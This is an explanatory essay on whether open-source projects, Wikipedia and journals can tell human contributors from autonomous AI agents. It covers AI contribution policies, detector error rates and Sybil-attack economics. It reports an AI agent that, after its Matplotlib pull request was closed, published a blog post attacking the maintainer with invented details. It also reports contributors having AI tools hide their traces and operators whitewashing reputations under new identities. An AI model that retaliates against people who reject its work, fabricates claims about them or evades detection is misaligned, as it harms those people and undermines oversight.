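# Can open commons reliably tell human contributors from autonomous agents?

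## Open projects and the arrival of AI contributors

Open-source software projects, Wikipedia and scholarly journals are open commons, meaning shared bodies of work that grow through contributions from strangers. For most of their history, the people who ran them could assume that a stranger was a person who had spent some time on the contribution. Since 2025 neither assumption has been safe. Some contributors submit code or text that an AI system produced for them. Others are autonomous agents, AI systems that find a task, do it, submit the result and answer comments without a person approving each step. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that starts it, may pay little attention to what it does afterwards.

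Many projects now have rules that treat people and agents differently. These rules assume that someone can tell the two apart, but it is far from settled whether any check can do so across thousands of submissions.

### How outsiders contribute

Anyone may read and copy an open-source project's code, but only a few people, the maintainers, may change the official version. An outsider who wants to help usually starts from the project's issues, a public list of faults and wanted features described by users and maintainers. The outsider copies the code, changes the copy and sends a pull request, which proposes the change to the maintainers. Reviewers read it, ask questions and request revisions, and then a maintainer either merges the change into the official version or closes the request. Most of this happens in public on a hosting site such as GitHub.

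Maintainers of open projects spend part of their time teaching newcomers. The maintainers of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, label some easy, well-documented tasks "good first issues". According to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, newcomers can also get help with their first attempts at a monthly meeting and in a private chat room, and they should finish one pull request before opening another. A beginner's first fix can take a maintainer more time than it saves, but the project benefits later if the beginner stays.

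Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, and the changes appear at once. Other editors check them only afterwards and undo those they object to. Automated editing programs, called bots, have worked there since 2002, but each needs approval before it starts. At a journal, the editor has a role like the maintainer's, sending manuscripts to outside scholars for peer review and accepting or rejecting them based on that advice.

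Until recently, all these queues stayed manageable because contributions took work to write. A programmer who wanted to send ten pull requests had to write ten changes, and few people had the time or the skill. Maintainers could also infer from a working change that its author had probably read the surrounding code, could answer questions about it and cared enough about the result to spend an evening on it.

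*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of project rules on AI, observes that generative AI has brought the effort of producing a plausible pull request close to zero, while the effort of reviewing one stays high or even rises. Polish is no longer a useful signal of quality. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, complained of AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". Those of FastAPI, a framework for web services, called low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". The trouble also comes from established contributors. When a member of the steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines generated by an AI coding tool, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project.

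### The Matplotlib case

In all those examples, a person submitted the AI's work to the project. In February 2026, a dispute at Matplotlib drew wide attention to agents that submit work themselves. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer at its centre, described it in a series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

Shambaugh had found a way to make one small operation in the library run faster. He explained in the second post that he spent longer describing the fix and measuring its effect than he would have spent making it, because he wanted to leave it for a beginner. The issue carried the "good first issue" label. On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun, under the persona "MJ Rathbun", answered with pull request 31132. According to a cached copy at Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the account proposed replacing one routine for joining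 arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent, for gains of 24 and 36 per cent. Both figures came from the benchmarks in the issue.

Shambaugh closed the request, commenting that the account was an OpenClaw agent, according to its own website, and that the issue was for human contributors. Mossdorf quotes the comment in *WTF*, a report for the German outlet heise. OpenClaw, then only weeks old, is free software for running agents on one's own computer. Matplotlib's general policy at the time already required a person in the loop for new code who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. The issue's label was a further ground for closing the request, because the effort of teaching and building a community, Shambaugh wrote, "is wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would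 not have merged the code from anyone.

The account replied under the closed request with a link to an article on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Its comment, which The Register reproduced in *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), read "Judge the code, not the coder". The blog article, about 1,100 words long, used Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to insecurity and prejudice, and included invented details. According to Mossdorf, it also contrasted the 36 per cent gain in the agent's rejected request with a 25 per cent gain that Shambaugh had contributed earlier. The 36 per cent figure came from Shambaugh's own issue.

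An apology appeared on the blog the next day, and the account kept sending pull requests to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where readers had come to its article directly rather than through the full discussion.

Several days later the operator got in touch anonymously, and The Shamblog published the account in *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between AI models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it was doing. Its instructions were to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. The operator supervised it only through messages of five to ten words. When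 the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

A text file set the agent's personality. It included lines such as "Don't stand down" and called the agent a "scientific programming God", but it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass a model's safety training. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines were added.

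Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that there was no agent and a person was posing as one. The best evidence for autonomy is the account's GitHub activity, which ran without a break for 59 hours and included the pull request, the attack and the apology. It is very unlikely that a person sat at the keyboard for that long, but the operator, who was anonymous and released no logs, could have sent the agent a brief instruction at any point. Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the case on his blog, made much the same point: an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but prompting one to do it is trivial.

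Even after a public investigation and something like a confession, nobody could say for certain how far a person had been involved. Whether the account belonged to an agent at all was an easier question, but it could be answered from the start only because the agent's website identified it as one. "I think I totally got lucky in this case," Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), an interview in an actuarial magazine. The agent's plainly nonhuman writing style and his own technical background also helped, though he expected the style to become less useful as a clue. Most of the low-quality work reaching Matplotlib, he added, still came from people driving chatbots or agents, and in those cases there is no website to consult.

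Other maintainers have had less evidence to judge by. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended the project's cash rewards after two years of worthless AI-written security reports, to remove the incentive for sending them. He told The Register that he believed people had forwarded those reports from AI tools but could not be entirely sure, and that he doubted he would notice immediately if an AI were arguing with him on its own.

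Wikipedia had a similar case in March 2026. An account called TomWikiAssist had published several articles, and when a volunteer asked about it, the agent replied that it was an AI, as ForkLog reported. Editors blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval, which Wikipedia had prohibited long before AI agents appeared. The agent then complained on its own blog, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, though it conceded that the block followed Wikipedia's policies. One Wikipedia editor thought it fortunate that this bot had operated openly, since others have an interest in concealing what they are. Both of these agents were discovered because they declared themselves, so the two cases can't show how many others did not.

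### What 67 projects decided

Matplotlib was one of many projects writing rules by then. Yang and colleagues analysed 67 cases, using the latest texts available as of February 2026. They began with the 800 most-starred code collections on GitHub (a star is a user's bookmark, a rough measure of popularity) and removed those that held no software. Two researchers independently searched the rest for explicit rules on AI contributions, and only 37 projects had any. The researchers then read the discussions in which those projects had adopted their rules and followed links to policies elsewhere until they found no new cases, which added 30. The final set consisted of 58 individual projects and 9 wider communities, and the median adoption date among the individual projects was November 2025.

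A sample built this way over-represents famous projects and projects that cite one another, so its proportions do not apply to open source as a whole. It is useful for the reasoning it records, which Yang and colleagues sorted into three orientations.

Fourteen projects prohibit AI-generated contributions. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, declines any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content" because its maintainers consider the copyright status of such content unsettled. Forty projects, the largest group, allow AI-assisted work within limits and hold a person accountable for it. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, allow AI "solely in an assistive capacity" and require contributors to disclose all use. The remaining thirteen projects judge contributions only on quality. At curl, the same duties on licensing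 and quality apply "independent if AI is used or not". The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Twenty-three projects mixed two kinds of reasoning, and most disagreements between the two coders were about whether a project belonged in the second group or the third.

The orientations differ in how much a maintainer has to know about the contributor. A ban like QEMU's depends on knowing how the code was produced, and its use of the word "believed" implies that maintainers will often be acting on suspicion. Under llama.cpp's rule, maintainers need honest disclosure and a person who will take responsibility for the work. Many projects with similar rules also require contributors to explain what they submit. curl's maintainers can ignore how the code was produced, but they still have to read every submission, and their time for reading is scarce.

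Some of the measures in the study don't depend on telling agents from people. The maintainers of Jaeger, a tool for tracing faults in large systems, cap the number of pull requests that a new contributor may have open at once. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to address an existing issue. tldraw, a drawing tool, has stopped accepting outside pull requests until GitHub offers better controls. Because these limits apply equally to agents and people, they also delay or exclude keen beginners. The maintainers of JabRef, a reference manager, instead wrote a file of instructions that forbids agents to write entire pull requests or automate submission, which helps only with agents that read the file and comply.

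Yang and colleagues did not test whether any of these rules work. They note that little is known even about how often contributors follow the disclosure requirement.

### Rules in late 2026

Since February, several communities have tightened their rules. By June, Matplotlib's guide barred outside agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by opening issues, sending pull requests or commenting. Pull requests now include a field for disclosing AI use, and the maintainers close AI-generated answers to good first issues. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, takes the same position on beginners' tasks in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, arguing that an AI tool cannot take part in the learning such tasks offer. At SciPy, a library for scientific computing, a contributor suggested barring first-time contributors from using AI to write any code.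 The suggestion relied on contributors' own declarations, which Jake, in *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, admitted was imperfect. Someone replied that the problem was low effort, which also occurs without AI.

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a rule that prohibits using large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own prose if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). The month before, German Wikipedia had voted 208 to 108 for a broader ban that also covers discussion pages (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated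 content*, 2026).

Not everyone has moved towards prohibition. A contributor to F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, proposed in its *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* that the project borrow a new policy from the Linux distribution Debian under the heading "Responsible Use of Generative AI".

Code-hosting sites are also changing their rules. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts free-software projects, voted 358 to 144 to exclude projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools (OMG! Ubuntu, *Codeberg bans AI generated code*, 2026). SourceHut, a smaller host, decided in August to change its terms after a debate among its users (SourceHut, *ToS changes and LLMs*, 2026).

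Codeberg's ban applies to whole projects rather than single contributions, but enforcing it raises the same difficulty. Codeberg wrote in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that it would not put much effort into automatic code scanning. Its informal guidelines rely instead on circumstantial signs. A project is probably safe if it has an active community or a substantial history from before language models, but it may not be if it uses far more storage and computing than its few members could plausibly need for handwritten work. The programmer Armin Ronacher objected in *Codeberg Divides* that the rule is vague and probably hard to enforce, since even an author may not know how much of a recent project a machine wrote.

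Codeberg also reported that when people tried to spot AI use by eye, they wrongly accused contributors who had put real work into analysing a problem, while other contributors told their AI tools to hide the traces. Reviewers responded by searching submissions more closely for signs of machine writing, and the mistrust grew.

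## What telling people and agents apart would require

The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines across 95 files, judging it likely to be AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, conclude that the evidence does not show which account is right. Even if the maintainer and contributor had agreed on the facts, they might still have disagreed about the answer, because "human or agent?" combines several questions.

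### Five questions

A project may want to know whether a person is behind an account and whether that person is posing as several contributors. It may also want to know whether the person made the work, understands it, and takes responsibility for it if something goes wrong.

The answers can differ for the same contribution. Someone who runs five accounts and writes every line by hand is a person who made and understands the work, but is not five people. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) draws a similar distinction for student essays. A student may be the true author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, so evidence of authorship does not show that the student followed the rules.

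Different rules require knowing different things about a contributor. GitHub's *Terms of Service* require a human to create each account and hold its owner responsible for what happens under it. Each person may have one free account, plus one free "machine account" for automated tasks. These rules don't cover who wrote a contribution or who understands it, so individual projects have to set their own. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Only 14.9 per cent forbid AI-generated code, a rule that depends on who or what made the work. By contrast, 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the change, and 43.4 per cent make the contributor accountable. Nearly half require disclosure, which relies on the contributor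 to say who or what made the work.

### A ladder of cases

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) sorts AI contributions into four modes, from a person using AI as an aid to an agent acting without approval for each action. A slightly finer scale, starting with an author who uses no AI, shows where the answers differ.

| Case | Is there a person? | Did the person make the work? | Does the person understand it? | Does the person answer for it? |
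|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided author | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Author with autocompletion | Yes | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
| Person directing an agent | Yes | In part | Varies | Usually |
| Person pasting an agent's replies | Yes | Hardly | Doubtful | In name |
| Agent running unattended under a person's account | Only as the account's owner | No | No | In name |
| Agent openly labelled | Only as its operator | No | Not necessarily | If the operator is known |

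The table leaves out whether the contributor is only one person, because someone in any of these cases could hold several accounts.

Autocompletion is hard to classify. The maintainers of the programming language Rust adopted a policy in August 2026 that gives autocompletion no special treatment. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with repetitive strain injury described using it to save keystrokes on code they had already decided on. Others pointed out that the same tools suggest whole blocks, or edits across several functions. The media player's contributor could therefore have been telling the truth about autocompletion and still have submitted a lot of machine-written code.

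People who direct agents are often contributors the project already trusts. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), Claude Code and OpenAI Codex work from the developer's own account, and Cursor usually does too. Of the 92,042 review comments on agents' work that Farrag studied, 53 per cent were on pull requests submitted this way. About half the comments on Cursor's pull requests were on work submitted by an owner, member or collaborator of the project. In all these cases, an account check would correctly find a person, but it would not show whether that person or an agent wrote the code.

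When a contributor pastes an agent's replies into the discussion, the reviewer is in effect talking to a language model. The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) lists this copying among the three main problems that language models have caused its community. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, says that passing maintainers' feedback to a model "doesn't help anyone grow". A rule against autonomous agents may not cover this contributor, who sends each message by hand.

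MJ Rathbun, the agent in the Matplotlib dispute, comes close to the unattended case, although it had its own accounts. It also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, whose maintainers had adopted an AI policy only weeks before. They had written the policy for people using AI tools, assuming that someone would answer for each submission. Someone objected on the project's mailing list that nobody would answer for an autonomous agent's submissions. Manita proposed an amendment the next day, but SymPy had not adopted it by May, according to Manita and Amari. Under GitHub's terms, some person was responsible for the agent's account, but nobody at either project knew who.

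Projects do not need to detect agents that are openly labelled. Copilot, Devin and Google Jules open pull requests from recognisable bot accounts, so a project can decide whether it wants them. LLVM's policy bans agents, labelled or not, from acting in its spaces without human approval, with one approved exception for a bot that maintains build files.

Where a project draws its line on this ladder also determines what counts as an error. Schnell observes that every collection of "AI" and "human" texts depends on some rule for reducing a complicated writing history to one of two labels. A detector can learn that rule very well and still be of little use to someone who draws the line elsewhere. For example, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely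 labeled these essays "AI". When the label "mixed" was also counted as AI use, the rate of false accusations rose for both detectors and became much higher for Pangram.

### The argument behind every filter

A CAPTCHA (an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), an identity check and an interview look like very different things. As ways of keeping agents out, they all depend on the same four premises:

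1. People have some property that agents lack.
2. The project can observe that property when the contribution arrives.
3. A willing person cannot transfer the property, or the proof of it, to an agent.
4. Checking it costs reviewers and honest newcomers little.

If any of them fails, the filter either lets agents through or costs more than it saves.

The first premise is safest for physical or legal properties and weakest for skills. An agent has no birth certificate and nobody can sue it, but it can produce fluent explanations. People, for their part, now submit working code they cannot fully explain, according to a blog post from the software company madewithlove. A test of understanding may therefore separate careful contributors from careless ones instead of people from agents.

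The second premise is difficult because who made the work is a fact about the past. Schnell contrasts inspecting a finished text, where the evidence is already fixed, with questioning its author, where each answer can suggest the next question. Questioning produces new evidence, but mostly about what the person understands now, and it can't show who typed the original. Accountability is even harder to observe at submission, because it is mainly tested later, when something breaks and somebody has to deal with it.

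Researchers who study agents face the same difficulty, even with far more time than a maintainer has. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classified pull requests by the markers that tools leave and by what contributors said about their own AI use. It counted everything else as purely human, so it describes its figure for AI authorship as a lower bound. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that sorting by submitter may attribute agents' code to people. Horikawa and colleagues report such mislabelling in one widely used dataset, where 5.0 per cent of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human contained explicit agent identifiers.

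The third premise concerns cooperation, which differs from ordinary computer security because nobody has to steal or forge a credential if its rightful holder is willing to share it. GitHub's terms restrict each login to one person, but a pull request does not show who or what was using the account. People may be able to lend even a credential that proves its holder is a unique person. However, a person who lets an agent act in their name is still responsible for what it does, provided that the project can find them.

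The burden in the fourth premise falls on both reviewers and honest contributors. LLVM's "golden rule" is that the benefit of a change must exceed the effort of reviewing it. An interview that takes longer than reading the code would break that rule before the review began. In the Rust thread, a contributor with more than 100 accepted or submitted changes over a decade complained that the community had moved their request for review to a channel called "llm-mentoring", and described the treatment as "extremely patronizing, bordering on insulting".

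Counting the people a project turns away misses those who never submit anything because of its rules. The post from madewithlove describes a hypothetical developer who uses AI to build a wanted feature in an unfamiliar language and tests it, but never submits it because the project closes such submissions unread. Hora and colleagues leave open whether bans and limits on newcomers are sustainable for a project in the long run.

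### What "reliably" means

A check can wrongly accept an agent as a person (false acceptance) or wrongly reject a person as an agent (false rejection). It could avoid all false acceptances by rejecting everyone, or all false rejections by accepting everyone, so a reliable check has to keep both rates low. It has to do this without too much expense or effort, and keep doing it after contributors learn about the check and adapt.

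Even then, the two error rates do not tell a maintainer what a flag means. That also depends on prevalence, the share of all submissions that come from agents. Call the prevalence p, the false-acceptance rate a and the false-rejection rate r. The check correctly flags a share p(1 − a) of all submissions, and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)r. The proportion of flags that are right is therefore

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r].

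Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions, 60 from agents and 940 from people. Its check catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people. It therefore flags 54 agents and 94 people, so only 36 per cent of the 148 flagged submissions come from agents.

The check in this example classifies about 900 of the 1,000 submissions correctly, but a check that never flagged anyone would classify about 940 correctly. The example's invented prevalence is close to a real one. Horikawa and colleagues found recognisable agent signatures on 5.9 per cent of the recent commits (saved changes to code) in their sample, and at that share only about a third of their best detector's flags were right.

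Catching more agents would improve the check much less than wrongly flagging fewer people. If the check caught all 60 agents, the proportion of correct flags would rise only to 39 per cent. If it still caught 54 but wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of people, the proportion would be 85 per cent. Axelsson made this point about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that missed nothing and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 would still be wrong in a third of its alarms. He expected that with many more false alarms than that, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

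Prevalence matters just as much. Schnell considers a hypothetical detector that correctly identifies 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of essays come from AI, only about 16 per cent of the essays it flags are AI-written. If half come from AI, 95 per cent are. An advertised accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a maintainer who doesn't know how much of the project's own queue comes from AI.

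Few maintainers can know how common agents are among their contributors, because counting agents requires a way to recognise them, which the project lacks. Counts based on visible markers miss unmarked agents. Prevalence also depends on how much AI involvement the project counts. It may be very high if every author who uses autocompletion counts as an AI contributor, and tiny if only unattended agents do. The same tool could be adequate for identifying AI-assisted authors but useless for identifying unattended agents.

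How accurate a flag must be depends on what happens to the flagged contribution. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label pull requests that seem to involve no human "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a person responds. Someone flagged by mistake can reply to keep the pull request open, but an autonomous agent can write a reply too. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, has a policy of rejecting pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. A mistaken flag there can get a person's whole submission rejected, and a proportion of 36 per cent would be very hard to defend.

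All these calculations assume fixed error rates, but Schnell notes that the rates change as developers update their models, people change how they write, and people and models edit each other's work. Contributors who want to avoid a check have a further reason to change. Suppose the agents in the invented example adapt until the check catches 45 per cent of them instead of 90. It would then flag 27 agents and the same 94 people, and the proportion of correct flags would fall from 36 per cent to 22.

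## Sybil attacks and the price of a new identity

Checks on contributors usually end in a decision about an account, such as accepting its work, closing its request or blocking it. But the person behind a blocked account can open another, and someone who wants more influence than one account allows can open several. GitHub has a one-account rule, but it requires only a valid email address for a free account, not a real name.

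In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by controlling many identities. Douceur (2002) introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* and proved that a group of strangers with no central authority cannot rule out such attacks, except under conditions that no large system meets.

### Douceur's result

Douceur writes about peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers that belong to many owners. These systems often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one dishonest owner cannot destroy or falsify it. This precaution fails if one owner holds all the copies. Douceur therefore distinguishes an entity, the party that really exists, from an identity, the name it uses. He asks how a computer that receives only messages could tell whether two identities belong to two entities.

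A system could check a new identity by asking a trusted authority, running its own tests, or relying on vouching from identities it has already accepted. Without an authority, only the last two remain, which Douceur calls direct and indirect validation.

In direct validation, the tester sets each identity a task that uses up resources, such as storing a large block of data or solving a computational puzzle. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest member, so a party with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ρ members. Suppose a puzzle takes an old laptop one minute at full power. A party with 100 times the laptop's computing power can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and hold 100 identities. Among 900 honest members with one identity each, it would have a tenth of the votes. Making the puzzle ten times harder would cut its identities to ten, but would also shut out every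 honest member with less than ten times the laptop's power.

Even the limit of 100 holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the party can reuse the same resources to pass the test for any number of identities, one after another. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the data. But honest members then have to give up most of their disk space indefinitely. An open project admits newcomers at any time, so its contributors can't all take a test together.

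Indirect validation accepts a new identity if a set number of already accepted identities vouch for it. A party with 100 accepted identities can supply 100 vouchers, so a rule requiring 100 or fewer does not restrain it. A party with minimal resources can also gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times. With 90 honest members and a rule of three vouchers, it could show a different identity to each group of three and get 30 accepted.

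Douceur concludes that a system without an authority needs all its members to have nearly equal resources, must test all identities at once, and must require more identities to vouch for a newcomer than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions neither reasonable to assume nor possible to enforce on a large scale.

The proof does not apply directly to GitHub, which is a central authority and could demand documents from everyone who signs up. Its one-account rule is weak because an email address is poor evidence of a distinct person. Douceur also warned that many systems rely on an authority without their designers noticing. For example, a network that distinguishes members by their internet addresses depends on the organisation that allocates them.

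### What extra accounts can gain

Extra accounts are of little use when the work is easy to check. Levine, Shields and Margolin, in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, give the example of factoring a large number, where false identities cannot convince anyone that they have done it unless they have. Code is partly like this, since a hundred accounts praising a faulty change do not make it work. But finding the fault takes a reviewer's time, and extra accounts can use up more of it. Under a cap on open pull requests like Jaeger's, someone with ten accounts can have ten times as many open.

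Accounts also matter wherever a community counts how many people support something. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns in GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024. Its method looked for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within short periods. One repository, which hid a program for stealing cryptocurrency, had 111 stars, of which at least 109 looked fake. In a malware campaign already known from other evidence, the method detected 76 per cent of the accounts.

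Some fake stars come from Sybil attacks, in which a seller controls a batch of accounts, while others come from real people who trade stars or accept gifts for them. A strict limit of one account per person would hinder these sellers but wouldn't affect real people who each use a single account.

### What each defence assumes about the attacker

Levine and colleagues sorted 90 papers that mention Sybil attacks. About half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or offered no solution. Most of the others tried to make identities expensive, which works only if the attacker's budget has the right limits.

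Certification relies least on assumptions about an attacker's wealth. If an authority gives each person only one certificate, a rich attacker gets no more than anyone else, unless they buy forged papers or other people's certificates. Levine and colleagues point out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each person gets only one. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

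Resource tests assume that the attacker is not much richer than an ordinary member, or at least needs more identities than it can afford. A common test is to send a code to a phone number. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), sellers charged an average of $0.26 to get one account through this test in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification, so the price there depends partly on a central authority.

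The price of one verification can also overstate what an attacker pays per account, because several accounts may share a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference in *Identity Amortization*, using prices from 2013 and 2014. An account with its own verification code cost about 14.6 cents in all. If five accounts shared one SIM card, each cost between 3.4 and 9 cents, depending on the price of the card. A defender who multiplied the single-account price by the number of accounts would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

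Maleki and colleagues found that, at the higher card price, making single codes more expensive would raise the price for honest newcomers but not for the attacker. Limiting each number to three accounts would remove the attacker's saving without raising the price of a first account, though some of the burden would fall on people who legitimately need several accounts.

Recurring fees work only if the attacker can't keep paying. Levine and colleagues favour them over one-off charges because the cost rises with every identity the attacker maintains. Requiring computation works poorly because someone who has bought the machines can reuse them each time. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) instead proposes challenges that require live human effort. If each person can solve only a few in a given period, an attacker must hire more people to sustain more identities. This argument holds only while there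 are challenges that AI systems cannot solve.

Honest members have to do recurring work too, often when nobody is attacking. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Patel, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme in which every member receives a new puzzle every five seconds. Later designs adjust the difficulty to the circumstances. In the best of these, the work honest members do under heavy attack grows with the square root of the attacker's work, so an attacker who does 100 times as much work increases theirs only about tenfold.

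Defences based on trust between members, such as those that map who knows whom, assume an attacker cannot cheaply befriend honest people. Patel and colleagues suggest that language models may be able to do this, and that future work should put a price on each friendship.

### Free names and distrust of newcomers

When new identities are easy to get, a party that uses only one at a time can still abandon a bad reputation and start again, which researchers call whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a simple game to calculate the harm this does to everyone else.

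In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 points, while the cooperator loses 1. Players can look up the history of any name. After each round a share α of the players leaves, and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody gains by cheating. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. The players could threaten to stop all cooperation once anyone cheats, but a single malicious player or mistaken keystroke would then end cooperation for the whole group. The alternative is to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody gains by becoming one again, which Friedman and Resnick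 call making newcomers "pay their dues".

Under the dues-paying arrangement, newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leaves each round, the average is about 0.95, and established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. If a fifth leaves, the average falls to 0.89. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. When names are free, cooperation therefore requires some distrust of newcomers, including genuine ones who have done nothing wrong.

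The loss grows with turnover, which is a problem for a project that depends on a steady supply of beginners. Projects such as Matplotlib have also done the opposite of what the model recommends. They have set easy tasks aside for beginners and coached them, so established members in effect take on the burden that the model assigns to newcomers. This was manageable while few strangers came.

Friedman and Resnick found that newcomers' dues that benefit established members waste less than a slow start with little at stake. By that reasoning, a newcomer who does a dull but necessary chore helps the project more than one who only waits a month. But agents can do many chores at almost no cost to their operators, and a maintainer still has to review the results. Agents can wait just as easily. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain, requires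 new identities to wait before they gain influence, but calls the delay "a weak barrier for patient adversaries". Dues that deter an operator with thousands of agents could easily be too heavy for a student with one free evening.

An entry fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may also exclude poor but honest players. Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which an intermediary would issue each person only one name, without learning which name it was. This was an early form of what researchers now call a personhood credential.

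Scholarly publishing faces the same problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) considers an open network in which an author's identity is a cryptographic key that costs almost nothing to create. It lists whitewashing, or escaping a bad reputation by taking a new identity, among the threats. A good record does not fully protect against abuse either, because the operator of an AI agent could build a reputation, sacrifice it for one large gain and return under a new name, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes.

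### Many accounts, or one account run by an agent

How many accounts a party controls is a separate question from whether a person or an agent does the work, though large bot campaigns often involve both many accounts and agents. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of systems meant to give each person exactly one identity, sets two requirements for a test: it should be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and a person should be able to pass it once but not easily twice. A picture puzzle might meet the first requirement but fail the second, since a patient person can solve ten of them. A passport check might limit each holder to one pass but still fail the first requirement, because the holder can then hand the account to an agent.

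Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not tell an AI from "a human with a script". Limiting each person to one account would have reduced the total to about 17,000, but it would not have shown which of those accounts were posting an AI's work.

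A project also cannot solve this by counting agents instead of people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that agents have no body to register and that copying one costs almost nothing, so no current standard can guarantee that two agents are independent. A project can hope to count only the operators.

Suppose a project allows each account two open pull requests. An operator with 50 accounts can open 100. A perfectly enforced limit of one account per person would cut that to two, but an agent could still write both. If 50 people each let an agent use their only account, the project could again have 100 open pull requests without anyone breaking the limit.

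Reducing the number of agent submissions can make the remaining agents harder to identify. In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 submissions, 36 per cent of the check's flags were correct. If a limit on accounts cut the agents' submissions from 60 to 20 and people submitted as many as before, only 16 per cent of the flags would be correct.

The agent in the Matplotlib dispute sent its pull request and its reply from a single GitHub account, so a strict limit on accounts per person would not have kept it out. The limit could only have helped later, by preventing the operator from returning under a new name after a project had blocked the old one.

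## CAPTCHAs and the programs that solve them

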